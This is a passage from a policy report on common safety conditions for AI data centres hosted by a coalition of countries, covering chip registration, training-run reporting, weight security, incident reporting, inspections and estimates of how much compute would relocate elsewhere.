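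Common hosting conditions would require much less than any of these plans. They would not require a developer to change its model or a member to finance a laboratory. Leicht's argument about American resistance therefore applies mainly to reports on training and to inspections, which would give foreign officials a view into American companies' work. It applies less to a register of buildings and chips.

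Although Washington has less reason to break up a small agreement, members could still defect because they also have less reason to stay. If the only benefit of membership is better information about data centres, an offer of one large site might persuade a government to leave.

Leicht's point about limited leverage also depends on how governments negotiate. If they demand safety conditions first and access to models later, the first demand may leave them less leverage to secure access. They could instead negotiate a single agreement in which the host supplies land and power, the developer supplies access, and both accept the same security and reporting rules. This would fit Leicht's proposal, as long as the rules did not make the site unattractive to the developer.

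### Sorting the example conditions

Most members could probably accept site registration and the protection of model weights now. Owners already know how many chips they have, and governments need the figure for planning. Companies may object that the count is a commercial secret, but officials could keep it confidential. Protecting weights also serves American interests, since a theft from a site in Norway would harm the developer in California. The security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned in June 2026 of a likely imminent increase in cyberattacks. Members would agree most easily on a security standard that leading developers already meet. A much stricter standard could make sites more expensive, and some hosts would then want compensation.

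The members are divided over requiring reports on training runs and serious incidents. The EU has binding duties on both and South Korea has part of the necessary law, while Britain, Canada and Japan would have to add new rules. Training reports would place no burden on these countries' own developers at present, but the US government might see them as foreign regulation of American AI. Incident reports should meet less resistance if members begin with cyber incidents, for which some already have reporting systems, and later add harm caused by models.

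Governments and data centre owners would probably accept annual inspections only in return for a side payment, meaning a benefit that compensates them for agreeing to something they would otherwise refuse. Members would have to pass laws and hire inspectors, and owners would have to let officials into secure buildings that hold their customers' secrets. Japan and South Korea would also worry about the US government's reaction, and the Nordic hosts about losing customers. A faster grid connection might satisfy an owner. For a government, the most valuable benefit might be guaranteed access to frontier models. The hosts cannot provide this for one another and would have to obtain it from American developers, with the US government's consent.

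## Drafting conditions that every member could apply

Britain and Australia have both published lists of what they expect from data centres, Britain's Data Centre Covenant in October 2026 and Australia's Expectations in March. A coalition could borrow some of their wording and copy how they reward compliance. However, both lists contain little about AI safety, so the drafters would have to write most of the example conditions from scratch.

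### The British and Australian lists

HM Treasury makes the Covenant's five tests compulsory only for "strategic" data centres that want extra government help. Only the fifth test concerns security. Clark and colleagues link the Covenant to growing local opposition to new sites.

The title of the fifth test is "Strengthen Britain's security". According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a news site's summary, it asks data centres to do four things:

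- give the National Health Service and other public bodies computing that is safe and dependable;
- cooperate with the state's technical experts, such as the National Cyber Security Centre;
- pass "relevant information" to the government;
- join official exercises in deciding which essential services come first.

The third item might stretch to training runs, but "relevant information" is too vague for a company to know what it has to send.

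The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) gives priority in federal assessments to proposals that best match five aims. Energy-intensive proposals that do not closely match these aims lose this priority, but the government does not say it will reject them.

| Subject | Britain's Covenant | Australia's Expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | All data centres, with extra demands on strategic ones | New or expanded sites, except small ones |
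| Reward | Help with grid connections and planning | Priority in federal assessments |
| Energy | Cover the energy costs they create; support clean power | Add clean generation or storage; cover a share of network costs |
| Water and heat | Limit use of public water; reuse heat where practical | Use efficient cooling and, where possible, non-drinking water |
| Local benefit | Agree an investment plan with the community | Engage openly with the community and limit harm to it |
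| Jobs and industry | Fund apprenticeships; favour British suppliers and AI hardware | Fund apprenticeships; invest in Australian supply chains |
| Access to computing | Serve public services | Offer start-ups and researchers favourable terms |
| Security | Work with cyber authorities; share information; join exercises | Protect sensitive data; prepare for threats; control access |
| What the AI does | Nothing specific | Nothing |

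Eight of the ten headings in the two documents concern energy, the environment, jobs or other economic benefits. The other two cover security, mainly that of buildings, data and public services. A site could probably satisfy both governments even if its tenant trained the world's largest model there without telling either.

Other British and Australian schemes for data centres also lack conditions on AI safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) offers sites in selected British areas faster grid connections, planning help and cheaper electricity without attaching any such condition. New South Wales, where developers have proposed many of Australia's data centres, consulted in March 2026 on five principles about infrastructure and local effects. The closest existing duty is the EU AI Act's security requirement for the largest models,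 but a host cannot rely on it for a model sold only outside the EU.

Australia may have found another route. *Regulating the data centre boom* (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government is applying its Expectations through memoranda of understanding with companies, and that Anthropic signed the first on 1 April 2026. An agreement with a frontier developer could include safety terms that would make little sense in a landlord's planning permission. But each company negotiates separately, so the terms could soon differ between companies as well as between countries.

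### Binding rules or a price for faster approval

Rewards can give developers a strong incentive to accept conditions such as registering their chips. The British government estimates that its Growth Zones package could bring power to sites up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year.

But a reward gives the government no leverage over a company that does not need it, such as the owner of a 150 MW site that already has a grid connection. The government also grants the connection at the start, while the duty to report incidents lasts as long as the site runs. The government would therefore have to write the conditions into the connection agreement or the lease, with a penalty for breaking them.

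Unclear or circular terms weaken the incentive further. Britain has yet to define a "strategic" data centre, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate developers' decisions. To qualify as a Growth Zone, a site must show that it can get 500 MW of power by 2030, but the law firm Osborne Clarke points out that many developers could do so only with the priority access that qualifying would give them.

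Binding rules would reach every site, but some members would need new laws. A national government may also lack the power to impose such rules. In Australia the states and territories control development approvals, as the law firm Clayton Utz notes in *Great expectations*, so the federal government cannot simply add a condition to each building permit.

The members could instead agree on the result and let each government choose how to achieve it. Japan might use ministry guidance, Britain its planned cyber security law, and Australia its agreements with developers. The text would have to require every site above 100 MW to meet the conditions. Otherwise a member could offer companies a reward for complying, have none of them take it, and still claim to have kept its promise.

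### New sites and existing ones

Australia's Expectations apply only to new or expanded developments. A coalition that limited its conditions in the same way would lose little coverage in the long run. Europe 2031 forecasts that today's sites will make up only about a tenth of Europe's AI capacity in 2031.

If the rules exempted projects approved before they began, developers would hurry to get approval and could later fill the exempt buildings with new chips. To prevent this, the drafters could treat replacing the chips as a new development, since owners do so every three to six years anyway. Registration and incident reports need no building work, so they could apply to existing sites immediately. Owners could have until they next replace their chips to make expensive changes to walls, doors or wiring.

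### Identical rules or a common minimum

If the rules were identical, companies would fill in one set of forms and members could not undercut one another. But the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the figure in the example conditions, and the EU is unlikely to weaken its law to match Canada's.

A common minimum would let the EU keep its stricter rule, but it could also bring back the paperwork that common conditions are meant to avoid. If each government added a few questions, a cloud company with sites in eight countries would have to fill in eight different forms. The members could avoid most of this by using identical definitions and forms while letting each member set a lower threshold or a shorter deadline. A company would then report the same facts everywhere, though it might have to report more of its training runs in France than in Canada.

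### The draft text

The wording below turns the five example conditions into duties for particular companies. Like the conditions, it is an illustration. "Cloud operator" means the company that owns the chips, which may also be the landlord or the developer.

| Condition | Draft wording | Responsible company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Register the site, its owner, its tenants and the number of AI chips of each type before the first chips run. Update the entry every six months. | Landlord for the building, cloud operator for the chips |
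| 2. Training | Report any training run that uses the site and exceeds 10^26 operations in total, within 30 days of passing that figure. | Developer |
| 3. Model weights | Protect the unreleased weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the current edition of the members' standard. | All three, each for what it controls |
| 4. Incidents | Report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it, and send a full account within 15 days. | Any of the three that learns of it |
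| 5. Inspection | Admit inspectors once a year and show them the chips and the records behind the other four conditions. | Landlord for access, the other two for records |

The 100 MW threshold should refer to "rated IT load", the term in Britain's cyber security bill for the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation. If the threshold referred to total power, a site built to the Covenant's efficiency standard, which allows an overhead of 30% on top of the computing load, would reach it with 77 MW of equipment. A site with a 50% overhead would reach it with 67 MW.

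#### Registering sites and chips

An authority needs the register first because it cannot enforce the other conditions without knowing which companies to contact. Britain's bill provides a model. According to the government's factsheet, operators would have three months to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, their names, addresses and contacts. The bill would cover sites of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if the owner uses the whole site for its own computing. Ministers could add categories of information by regulation, so Britain might be able to require chip counts without another act of parliament. In its guide *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expected the bill to pass later in 2026 but its duties to begin only after ministers had made further regulations.

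The British duty falls on the data centre's operator, which in a rented building may not know which chips its tenants have installed and might copy the number from an old lease. The draft therefore requires the cloud operator to report the number of chips. It also requires a separate figure for each type, because 50,000 new chips can do far more work than 50,000 old ones.

#### Reporting large training runs

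The figure of 10^26 operations matches the thresholds in South Korean and Californian law, so developers already have a reason to measure their runs against it. A 100 MW site could reach it quickly. If it holds 50,000 chips and each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly what a developer might expect from Nvidia's GB200 generation, then:

50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second

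10^26 / (5 × 10^19) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

By the same calculation, an 80 MW site would need about 29 days. The example conditions would exempt that site, so a developer willing to wait another week could avoid the report. The members could close this gap by extending the training condition to smaller sites, at least those that could reach the threshold within a few months.

The draft counts all the computation in a training run, including work done abroad. Without this rule, a developer could perform 6 × 10^25 operations in Norway, copy the half-trained model to Canada, perform another 6 × 10^25 there and report to neither country.

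The developer has to make the report because it may be the only company that knows what the chips are computing. However, it may have no office in the host country, which would make a fine hard to collect. The cloud operator has a presence there, so the members could require it to include the reporting duty in its rental contracts and to stop serving a customer that refuses to report. The operator could also tell the authority which customers have rented enough chips to pass the threshold. The members would have to settle separately who may see the reports.

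#### Protecting model weights

The draft covers only unreleased weights, because thieves gain nothing by stealing weights that a developer has already published. The training threshold excludes small models, because otherwise every company with a modest private model would fall under the same expensive rules.

Each of the three companies controls part of the security. The landlord guards the building, the cloud operator runs the machines and the network, and the developer decides which of its staff can open the model's files. If the text made only the landlord responsible, the building could be well guarded while hundreds of the developer's employees could still download the model.

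The required level of protection is harder to define. Under Australia's Expectations, data centres should limit physical and digital access to authorised people. Britain's bill would require "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which Ofcom would judge with the help of a code of practice. Broad wording like this adapts easily to new threats, but a lenient government could accept much weaker protection than other members and still claim to apply the common rule. A detailed list of measures would be easier to check but would soon be out of date. The draft refers to the "current edition" of a separate standard, so that technical staff could revise the details without renegotiating the agreement.

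Members should also avoid relying on a single national certificate. Boulougouris and colleagues report that Australia stopped registering new providers under its Hosting Certification Framework in November 2025 while it reformed the scheme. If a coalition had accepted only that certificate, new Australian sites could not have complied, however secure they were.

#### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

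Large American developers already have to meet state deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A developer covered by both laws will need a system that can produce a report within three days, and sending a copy to a host government should add little work. If the coalition chose California's 15-day deadline instead of New York's, Canada might learn of an incident at a Canadian site 12 days after New York did.

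The draft requires a short warning within 72 hours of an incident and a full account within 15 days. The longer deadline could produce a better report, since a company may not understand an incident after three days. Some members may want to know sooner. Britain, for example, plans to require a first notice of cyber incidents within 24 hours.

The American laws apply to developers, so the host would add a duty for landlords and cloud operators. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to copy a model from a Canadian site. The landlord notices nothing, but the cloud operator sees an unusually large transfer, and the developer later works out which file was copied. If only the landlord had the duty, no company would have to report the theft. Under the draft, the cloud operator and the developer would each have to report it within 72 hours of learning about it.

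The drafters also have to decide what counts as a serious incident. Britain's bill would cover near misses, meaning events that could have had a significant impact. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, objected to an earlier proposal that would have made operators report events as minor as graffiti, along with risks that customers or network companies were responsible for. A short list of reportable events would answer most of this objection. It could include the theft or attempted theft of model weights, an intrusion into the machines or their control systems, and a model that causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control.

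#### Admitting an inspection

Inspectors would compare the chips with the register and ask to see the records behind the company's reports. Without visits, a landlord could register 50,000 chips and install 70,000 with little risk of discovery. Britain's bill would let Ofcom enter premises, examine equipment, interview staff and impose daily fines for continuing breaches. Britain could therefore use these planned powers for an annual visit, although Ofcom would need staff who understand AI chips.

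The bill exempts data centre services that the intelligence agencies provide or that handle secret government data. Other members would probably want a similar exemption. If it covered whole sites, one small room of military servers could keep inspectors out of a 300 MW data centre. The text should exempt the room and leave the rest of the building open to inspection.

### Sites divided to stay below the threshold

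A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to build just under it. Suppose a developer wants 150 MW of AI capacity in Canada. It creates two subsidiaries, which lease 75 MW buildings on neighbouring plots, each with its own address and grid connection, and join them with fibre-optic cables. Each building would count as a separate, exempt site, but the 75,000 chips across both could work on the same training run and pass 10^26 operations in about 15 days.

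The text could count all nearby buildings that the same company owns, controls or rents as one site. Distance alone would be a poor test, because two unrelated companies with 60 MW each in the same business park would count as a single 120 MW site, and neither could report on the other's chips. A better rule would group buildings if one company controls them and their chips can work on the same training run. If cables connect the buildings, the company should have to prove that the chips cannot work together in this way.

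A developer could also build in stages, opening with 95 MW and adding the rest later. The authority could prevent this by counting the capacity the developer has requested from the grid company. The Covenant already encourages developers to make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity they request.

Officials can apply these rules only if they know that the smaller buildings exist. Members could require registration from 10 MW and keep the other conditions for sites above 100 MW. A developer would then need at least 16 separate sites to keep 150 MW off the register. The register would have many more entries, though most would be short.

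Government benefits can also discourage developers from splitting projects. A British Growth Zone site needs access to 500 MW, so its developer has a reason to present the project as one large site. If the coalition's members offered faster grid connections only to sites above 100 MW, the Canadian developer would have to declare its two buildings as one site to get a faster connection, and would then have to accept the conditions.

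## Estimating how much compute would go elsewhere

The amount of compute that would go elsewhere depends on what the conditions cost a developer and how much more the host's site is worth to it than the best site outside the coalition. Suppose a site in Canada is worth $300 million more to a developer than its best alternative, in Texas. The developer would build in Canada if the conditions cost $60 million, but in Texas if they cost $400 million. Companies keep these differences in value secret, but an investment model from the Carnegie Endowment gives a starting point for estimating them.

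### Carnegie's investment model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the United States. They add up the owner's spending on chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes. They assume that each chip initially earns $10 an hour, is in use 70% of the time and is replaced every four years.

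Money that arrives later is worth less, so they discount future cash at about 6% a year after inflation. They also estimate what the site would be worth after twelve years, by multiplying its average yearly operating earnings by eight. In simplified form:

site value = sum over 12 years of (cash flow in year t / 1.06^t) + (8 × average yearly earnings) / 1.06^12

For an American site, the result is roughly $10 billion.

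The time to power is the number of months from a project's approval to its first running chips, averaged over two ways of getting power. In one, the developer generates electricity from gas on site until the grid connection is ready, and in the other it waits for the grid. An American project takes 18 months with gas and 30 months without, so the average is 24 months. The average is 22 months in the UAE, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

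Of all the cost factors that Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested, delay did the most damage:

| Delay at an American site | Lost value | Share of a $10 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 1.8% |
| 6 months | $353 million | 3.5% |
| 1 year | $543 million | 5.4% |
| 18 months | $877 million | 8.8% |

By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million.

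Discounting explains most of the loss. If all of a site's cash arrives a year late, its value falls by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, close to the 5.4% in the table. The same calculation gives about $145 million for three months, somewhat less than Carnegie's figure. The model discounts in whole years, so a delay that pushes chip purchases into the next year also postpones billions of dollars of spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that this makes the results uneven, and it is why a year's delay costs less than two six-month delays.

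#### Limits of the model

The model relies mainly on public data, but much of the relevant information is proprietary. Its timelines are judgements based on completed and announced projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in the American timelines and moderate-to-low confidence in the others. For example, their estimate of 39 months for an Indian site that waits for a grid connection rests mainly on two projects by one company. The timelines leave out early planning and permitting, which hosting conditions might slow.

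The delay losses are for an American site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the results for other countries are similar, though differences in initial costs change some of them. The model covers ten countries but not Japan, a likely coalition member, or Malaysia, one of its main competitors, so it cannot rank either of them.

The assumption that a site earns the same revenue everywhere may matter most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that cloud prices in most of the countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, while a one-year delay lowers it by less than that. A host whose customers pay slightly more could therefore keep a project despite a slower approval.

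### The cost of three months and the value of six

Countries A and B again offer a developer identical sites, and only A sets the example conditions. If the conditions add three months to A's approval, building there would cost the developer 1.8% of the site's value, so it builds in B.

Now suppose that A offers approval six months faster in return. The chips in A start three months before those in B, which is worth about $175 million (353 − 178), if gaining time is worth as much as losing it costs. If complying costs $5 million a year, or $60 million over twelve years, A still has an advantage of more than $100 million.

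However, A has to be able to keep its promise. Ministers can speed up a permit, but if the local grid has room for only one more site this year, moving one project forward delays another.

The conditions might also cause no delay. An authority can review a developer's security plans while the developer waits for a grid connection, so the review delays the opening only if it takes longer than that wait. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting usually runs alongside planning and logistics, and that getting energy is a bigger bottleneck. Delays of three months are common anyway. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide were delayed by at least that long in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The causes included grid connections, equipment and local objections.

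Most hosts compare less favourably with the United States. Adding three months and removing six cuts the time to power from 34 months to 31 in Britain, from 42 to 39 in Germany and from 40 to 37 in South Korea, all still well above the 24 months in the United States. A developer that cared only about speed would have chosen Texas before the coalition existed. Developers that choose Britain or Germany presumably have other reasons, such as local customers or data laws, which would also make them slower to leave.

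### Developers that value secrecy more than speed

Faster approval would not compensate every developer. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and wants no government to know about it. A coalition country would require the company to report the run and would admit inspectors to the site. The Carnegie model does not include this objection, but its revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. If the developer expects leaked reports to help its rivals and reduce the site's revenue by 2%, the site loses about 3.4% of its value, or $340 million. That is nearly as much as a six-month delay would cost, and more than the three-month lead A offers would be worth.

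Differences in law have already influenced where companies train models. The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) quotes an observer who said Chinese companies could still legally use advanced chips in Malaysia to train models, despite limits on quantity. The Diplomat (2024) reported that about 70% of the South-East Asian client base of GDS, a Chinese data centre operator, was Chinese. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, finds that Chinese workloads in Malaysia may rival or exceed American ones once rented space is included. The Chinese companies' choices show that a developer may choose a country for what the law allows there, but they are only indirect evidence about reporting rules, because these companies wanted chips that US export controls kept out of China.

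An average leakage rate would hide this problem. A coalition might lose 5% of its planned capacity as ordinary inference sites, or it might lose the same amount along with the only two training runs large enough to report. The second loss would reduce the coalition's knowledge of AI development far more. Members could make such losses less likely by keeping reports confidential, though a developer that wanted to hide a run from the governments themselves would still leave.

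### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore paused approvals of large new data centres in 2019, and investors turned to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which welcomed them. Johor gained $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne.

Before the pause took effect, Singapore added 768 MW of data centre capacity between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. The Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* reports that Johor had only 10 MW in early 2021. By May 2026, Johor had about 897 MW installed, close to Singapore's 1,000 MW, according to a Moody's estimate in Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*.

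These figures come from different sources, but other figures support the overall pattern. *Extracting green premium from data centres* (Zaikariah, 2026) puts the capacity of all of Malaysia at 128 MW in 2020, so Johor cannot have had much then. Some figures for Johor are larger because they include sites that have not yet been built. For example, DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW in February 2024, including early-stage projects.

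#### How much of the growth the pause explains

Singapore relaxed the pause in July 2022 but awarded only 80 MW in the following year, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). If it had kept adding 150 MW a year during the three years of the formal pause, it would have gained about 450 MW, half of Johor's growth of 887 MW. If it had continued at that rate from early 2021 to May 2026, it would have gained about 810 MW. Subtracting the 80 MW it awarded leaves 730 MW, about four-fifths of Johor's growth.

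By this estimate, the restrictions could account for between half and four-fifths of Johor's growth if every megawatt Singapore lost went there. Some of that capacity probably went elsewhere, which would lower the share. Without the restrictions, Singapore might also have grown faster than its old trend as demand for AI increased, which would raise the share.

There are several rival explanations:

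- Demand for generative AI has risen sharply since late 2022. Nikkei's *Malaysia's data center boom* links it, together with companies' efforts to diversify away from China, to investment in Malaysia, India, Indonesia and Thailand.
- Malaysia offers tax allowances of up to 100% of qualifying capital spending, as Zaikariah explains, as well as relatively cheap electricity.
- Malaysia's fast lane cut the time needed for an electricity connection from 36–48 months to 12, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* If that brought a site into operation even 18 months sooner, Carnegie's American figures would value the gain at $877 million.

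National tax breaks and worldwide demand cannot easily explain why the growth was concentrated in Johor. AMRO (2026), a body that monitors Asian economies, notes that the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur used to host most Malaysian data centres, but Johor now has about 80% of operating capacity. It calls the pause a "key catalyst". The pause does not fully explain the shift, however, because Johor's access to Singapore's undersea cables would have attracted companies even without it.

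#### What the case suggests about hosting conditions

A pause is much harsher than the example conditions because it stops developers from building at all. Johor therefore shows what can happen when a host refuses projects and a neighbour can serve the same customers, but not how many projects would leave if the host required developers to register chips.

Most of Singapore's existing sites stayed, and DC Byte's *Market Analysis* still describes the city as the prime location for work that needs high security and fast connections. New projects moved to a place close enough to work together with the existing sites.

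Johor's later history is a closer comparison because the state has since tightened its rules. It has vetted projects more strictly since 2024, increasingly requires renewable energy and has banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water. JLL still expects the projects now planned or under construction to raise Johor's capacity about eightfold to 7,000 MW, according to AsiaOne. An analyst at Savills, another property consultancy, sees growing interest in Thailand and thinks some investment may go there. Johor thus has both strict conditions and many projects in development, although developers may not build all of them.

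### A comparison with carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country puts a price on carbon, a steelmaker there may produce less and a competitor abroad may produce more. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and raises foreign emissions by 14, the rate is 14%.

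Branger and Quirion found the same average in a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, with a typical range of 5% to 25%. Studies of what happened after a policy took effect have often found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), for example, found no evidence that the EU's carbon market caused leakage from European manufacturing. However, carbon prices were low for much of the period they studied, and the EU gave exposed industries free emission permits, so the result is weak evidence about what a costly rule without compensation would do.

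Both cases suggest that a small extra cost seldom outweighs everything else that ties a plant to its location. A carbon price also resembles hosting conditions because both give companies a reason to exaggerate how many of them would leave.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Compute could move more easily than cement production, because cement is expensive to ship and a data centre's output travels by cable at almost no cost. What a factory pays under a carbon price rises with every tonne it emits, but most of the cost of the example conditions would come from a delay at the start. And a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, whereas a single unreported training run might matter more than a hundred inference sites.

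For a coalition, the useful leakage rate is the share of planned capacity that leaves its territory because of the hosting conditions. This differs from the leakage rate for a carbon price because hosting conditions are not meant to reduce computing in the way a carbon price is meant to reduce emissions, and chips that do not go to Canada will probably run somewhere else.

### The main hosts outside the coalition

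#### The United States

The United States is the most likely destination for projects that leave. It ranks second of the ten countries in the Carnegie model and already has the largest sites. Local opposition could weaken its position. Legislators in states including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills that would block new data centres, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed.

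If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada could both be members of the coalition. If they joined, a developer that left Germany for Finland would cause no leakage, because the same conditions would apply there. As more of the attractive hosts join, developers have fewer options outside the coalition.

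A large developer that moved a project from Canada to Texas would still have to follow California's and New York's incident-reporting rules, though no foreign inspector could visit the site.

#### The Gulf

Before the war with Iran, the UAE was the most attractive of the ten countries, with a site value 3.5% above the American one. Its government can direct state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority.

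In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that by September Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the UAE, and that customers had to move their work to other regions (*Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres (*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

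In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the effect of the war under two scenarios. A short war that delays construction by six months would make a UAE site worth 1.7% less than an American one. A long war that delays it by a year would make the site worth 7.8% less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place. These scenarios assume that war insurance costs 0.5% or 1% of the site's capital cost a year. One price quoted after the fighting began was $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%, so the loss could be larger if such prices last. The Gulf is now a much weaker competitor to the coalition, though a developer that mainly wants to avoid reporting might accept the danger.

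#### India

India competes by offering a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that use its data centres, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion to AI and data centres there, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million, about as much as a year's delay would cost. They leave it out of their ranking because the eligibility conditions were unclear. Including it would put India above the United States in an optimistic case, although American companies would still owe some US tax on their global profits.

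Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala say in *Rewiring digital nexus* (2026) that the law creating India's tax holiday left several questions unresolved. In August a new bill proposed to remove case-by-case approval and include leased data centres. Nasscom, India's technology industry body, welcomed the bill and argued against attaching unrelated conditions on investment or capacity to the holiday, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). India is therefore making entry simpler at a time when a coalition would be adding requirements. Slow grid connections remain India's main weakness.

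#### South-East Asia

Johor's planned 7,000 MW would equal about a quarter of the capacity that Europe, South Korea and Canada are known to be planning or running by 2030, though not all of it is for AI. Business Today Malaysia's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Fitch expects Johor to receive much of the demand that Singapore's latest award of 200 MW leaves unmet.

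Limited electricity and water may prevent Johor from taking on much more compute. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres could use about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035. The 19 operating sites requested 73.1 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.3 million, according to *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (EconoTimes, 2026). New US licence rules could also limit which customers the region serves.

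### Which projects would leave, and how many

The owner of a running site has little reason to leave. The site brings in nearly $200 million a month at first, so even one month offline during a move would cost more than a three-month delay to a new project. The risk of a move returns when the owner replaces the chips, though the owner would have to leave the building and its grid connection behind.

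Host countries could lose new training sites most easily, because training needs no rapid exchange with users and can take place thousands of miles away. Fortune (2025) points out that Malaysia therefore competes for training with sites all over the world. Services such as industrial robots and live translation may need a data centre nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such services to grow but say that signal travel time matters little in most current uses of AI. For now, data laws and customers' preferences probably keep more inference in a country than distance does.

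For a rough estimate of how much compute would go elsewhere, suppose that each planned site's advantage over its best outside alternative is between zero and 10% of the site's value, with projects spread evenly across that range. Conditions that cost 1.8% of a site's value would then move 18% of projects. If the advantages reach only 5%, the same cost would move 36%. The smaller range is plausible for developers that can build anywhere, because three countries in the Carnegie model are within about 5% of the United States.

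The table applies both assumptions to the 26.6 GW that Europe, South Korea and Canada would add by 2030 if developers built every announced project.

| Delay caused by the conditions | Cost as a share of site value | Leakage if advantages reach 10% | Leakage if advantages reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staff and paperwork only | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| One month | 0.6% | 6%, or 1.6 GW | 12%, or 3.2 GW |
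| Three months | 1.8% | 18%, or 4.8 GW | 36%, or 9.6 GW |

The calculation assumes an even spread and treats every project as if it were above 100 MW. It also omits developers that would go elsewhere to protect their secrets. By this rough estimate, a three-month delay could reduce the members' share of the world's AI compute in 2030 from 7.7% to between 5.1% and 6.4%. Conditions that the authorities check while projects wait for power would leave that share almost unchanged.

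## Making membership worth more than staying out

A government deciding whether to join has to compare membership with staying out while other hosts join. From outside, it could still benefit from members' reports of dangerous incidents and win some of the projects that the conditions drove away. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a common effort without contributing to it. If every host free-rides, no coalition forms, even if all would have preferred one. Climate negotiators face the same problem, which economists have modelled for decades.

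### Why voluntary agreements stay small

No court can force a country to keep a promise to cut pollution, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that countries keep only because it serves their own interests. He concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains the reasoning with ten identical countries. Each country's net benefit is:

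net benefit = 10Q − 0.125q²

Here q is the country's own cut in pollution and Q is the total cut by all ten. Every unit cut is worth 10 to each country, but only the country that makes the cut pays for it. A country acting alone stops at 40 units, where one more would cost it as much as it gains. If three countries form an agreement, each also counts the benefit to the other two, so each would cut 120 units while the seven outsiders stayed at 40.

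| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have joined, a third earns 4,600 whether it joins or not, so it may as well join. A fourth country's benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

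Members could threaten to abandon the agreement for good if anyone left. In theory this threat can hold any number of countries together, but it isn't credible, because after a defection the remaining countries would do better to start cooperating again. When Barrett allowed only credible threats, large agreements survived mainly where countries had little to gain from cooperating. In one FAO example about paying for conservation, 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when it was worth 0.02 units, but only three could when it was worth about 1,800.

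These results depend on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, the FAO report finds stable agreements of every size, from no members to full membership. Even so, Barrett's work suggests that a government should be suspicious of an agreement that everyone signs easily. Many hosts might agree to register their data centres, for example, because they would have done so anyway.

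### Nordhaus's climate club

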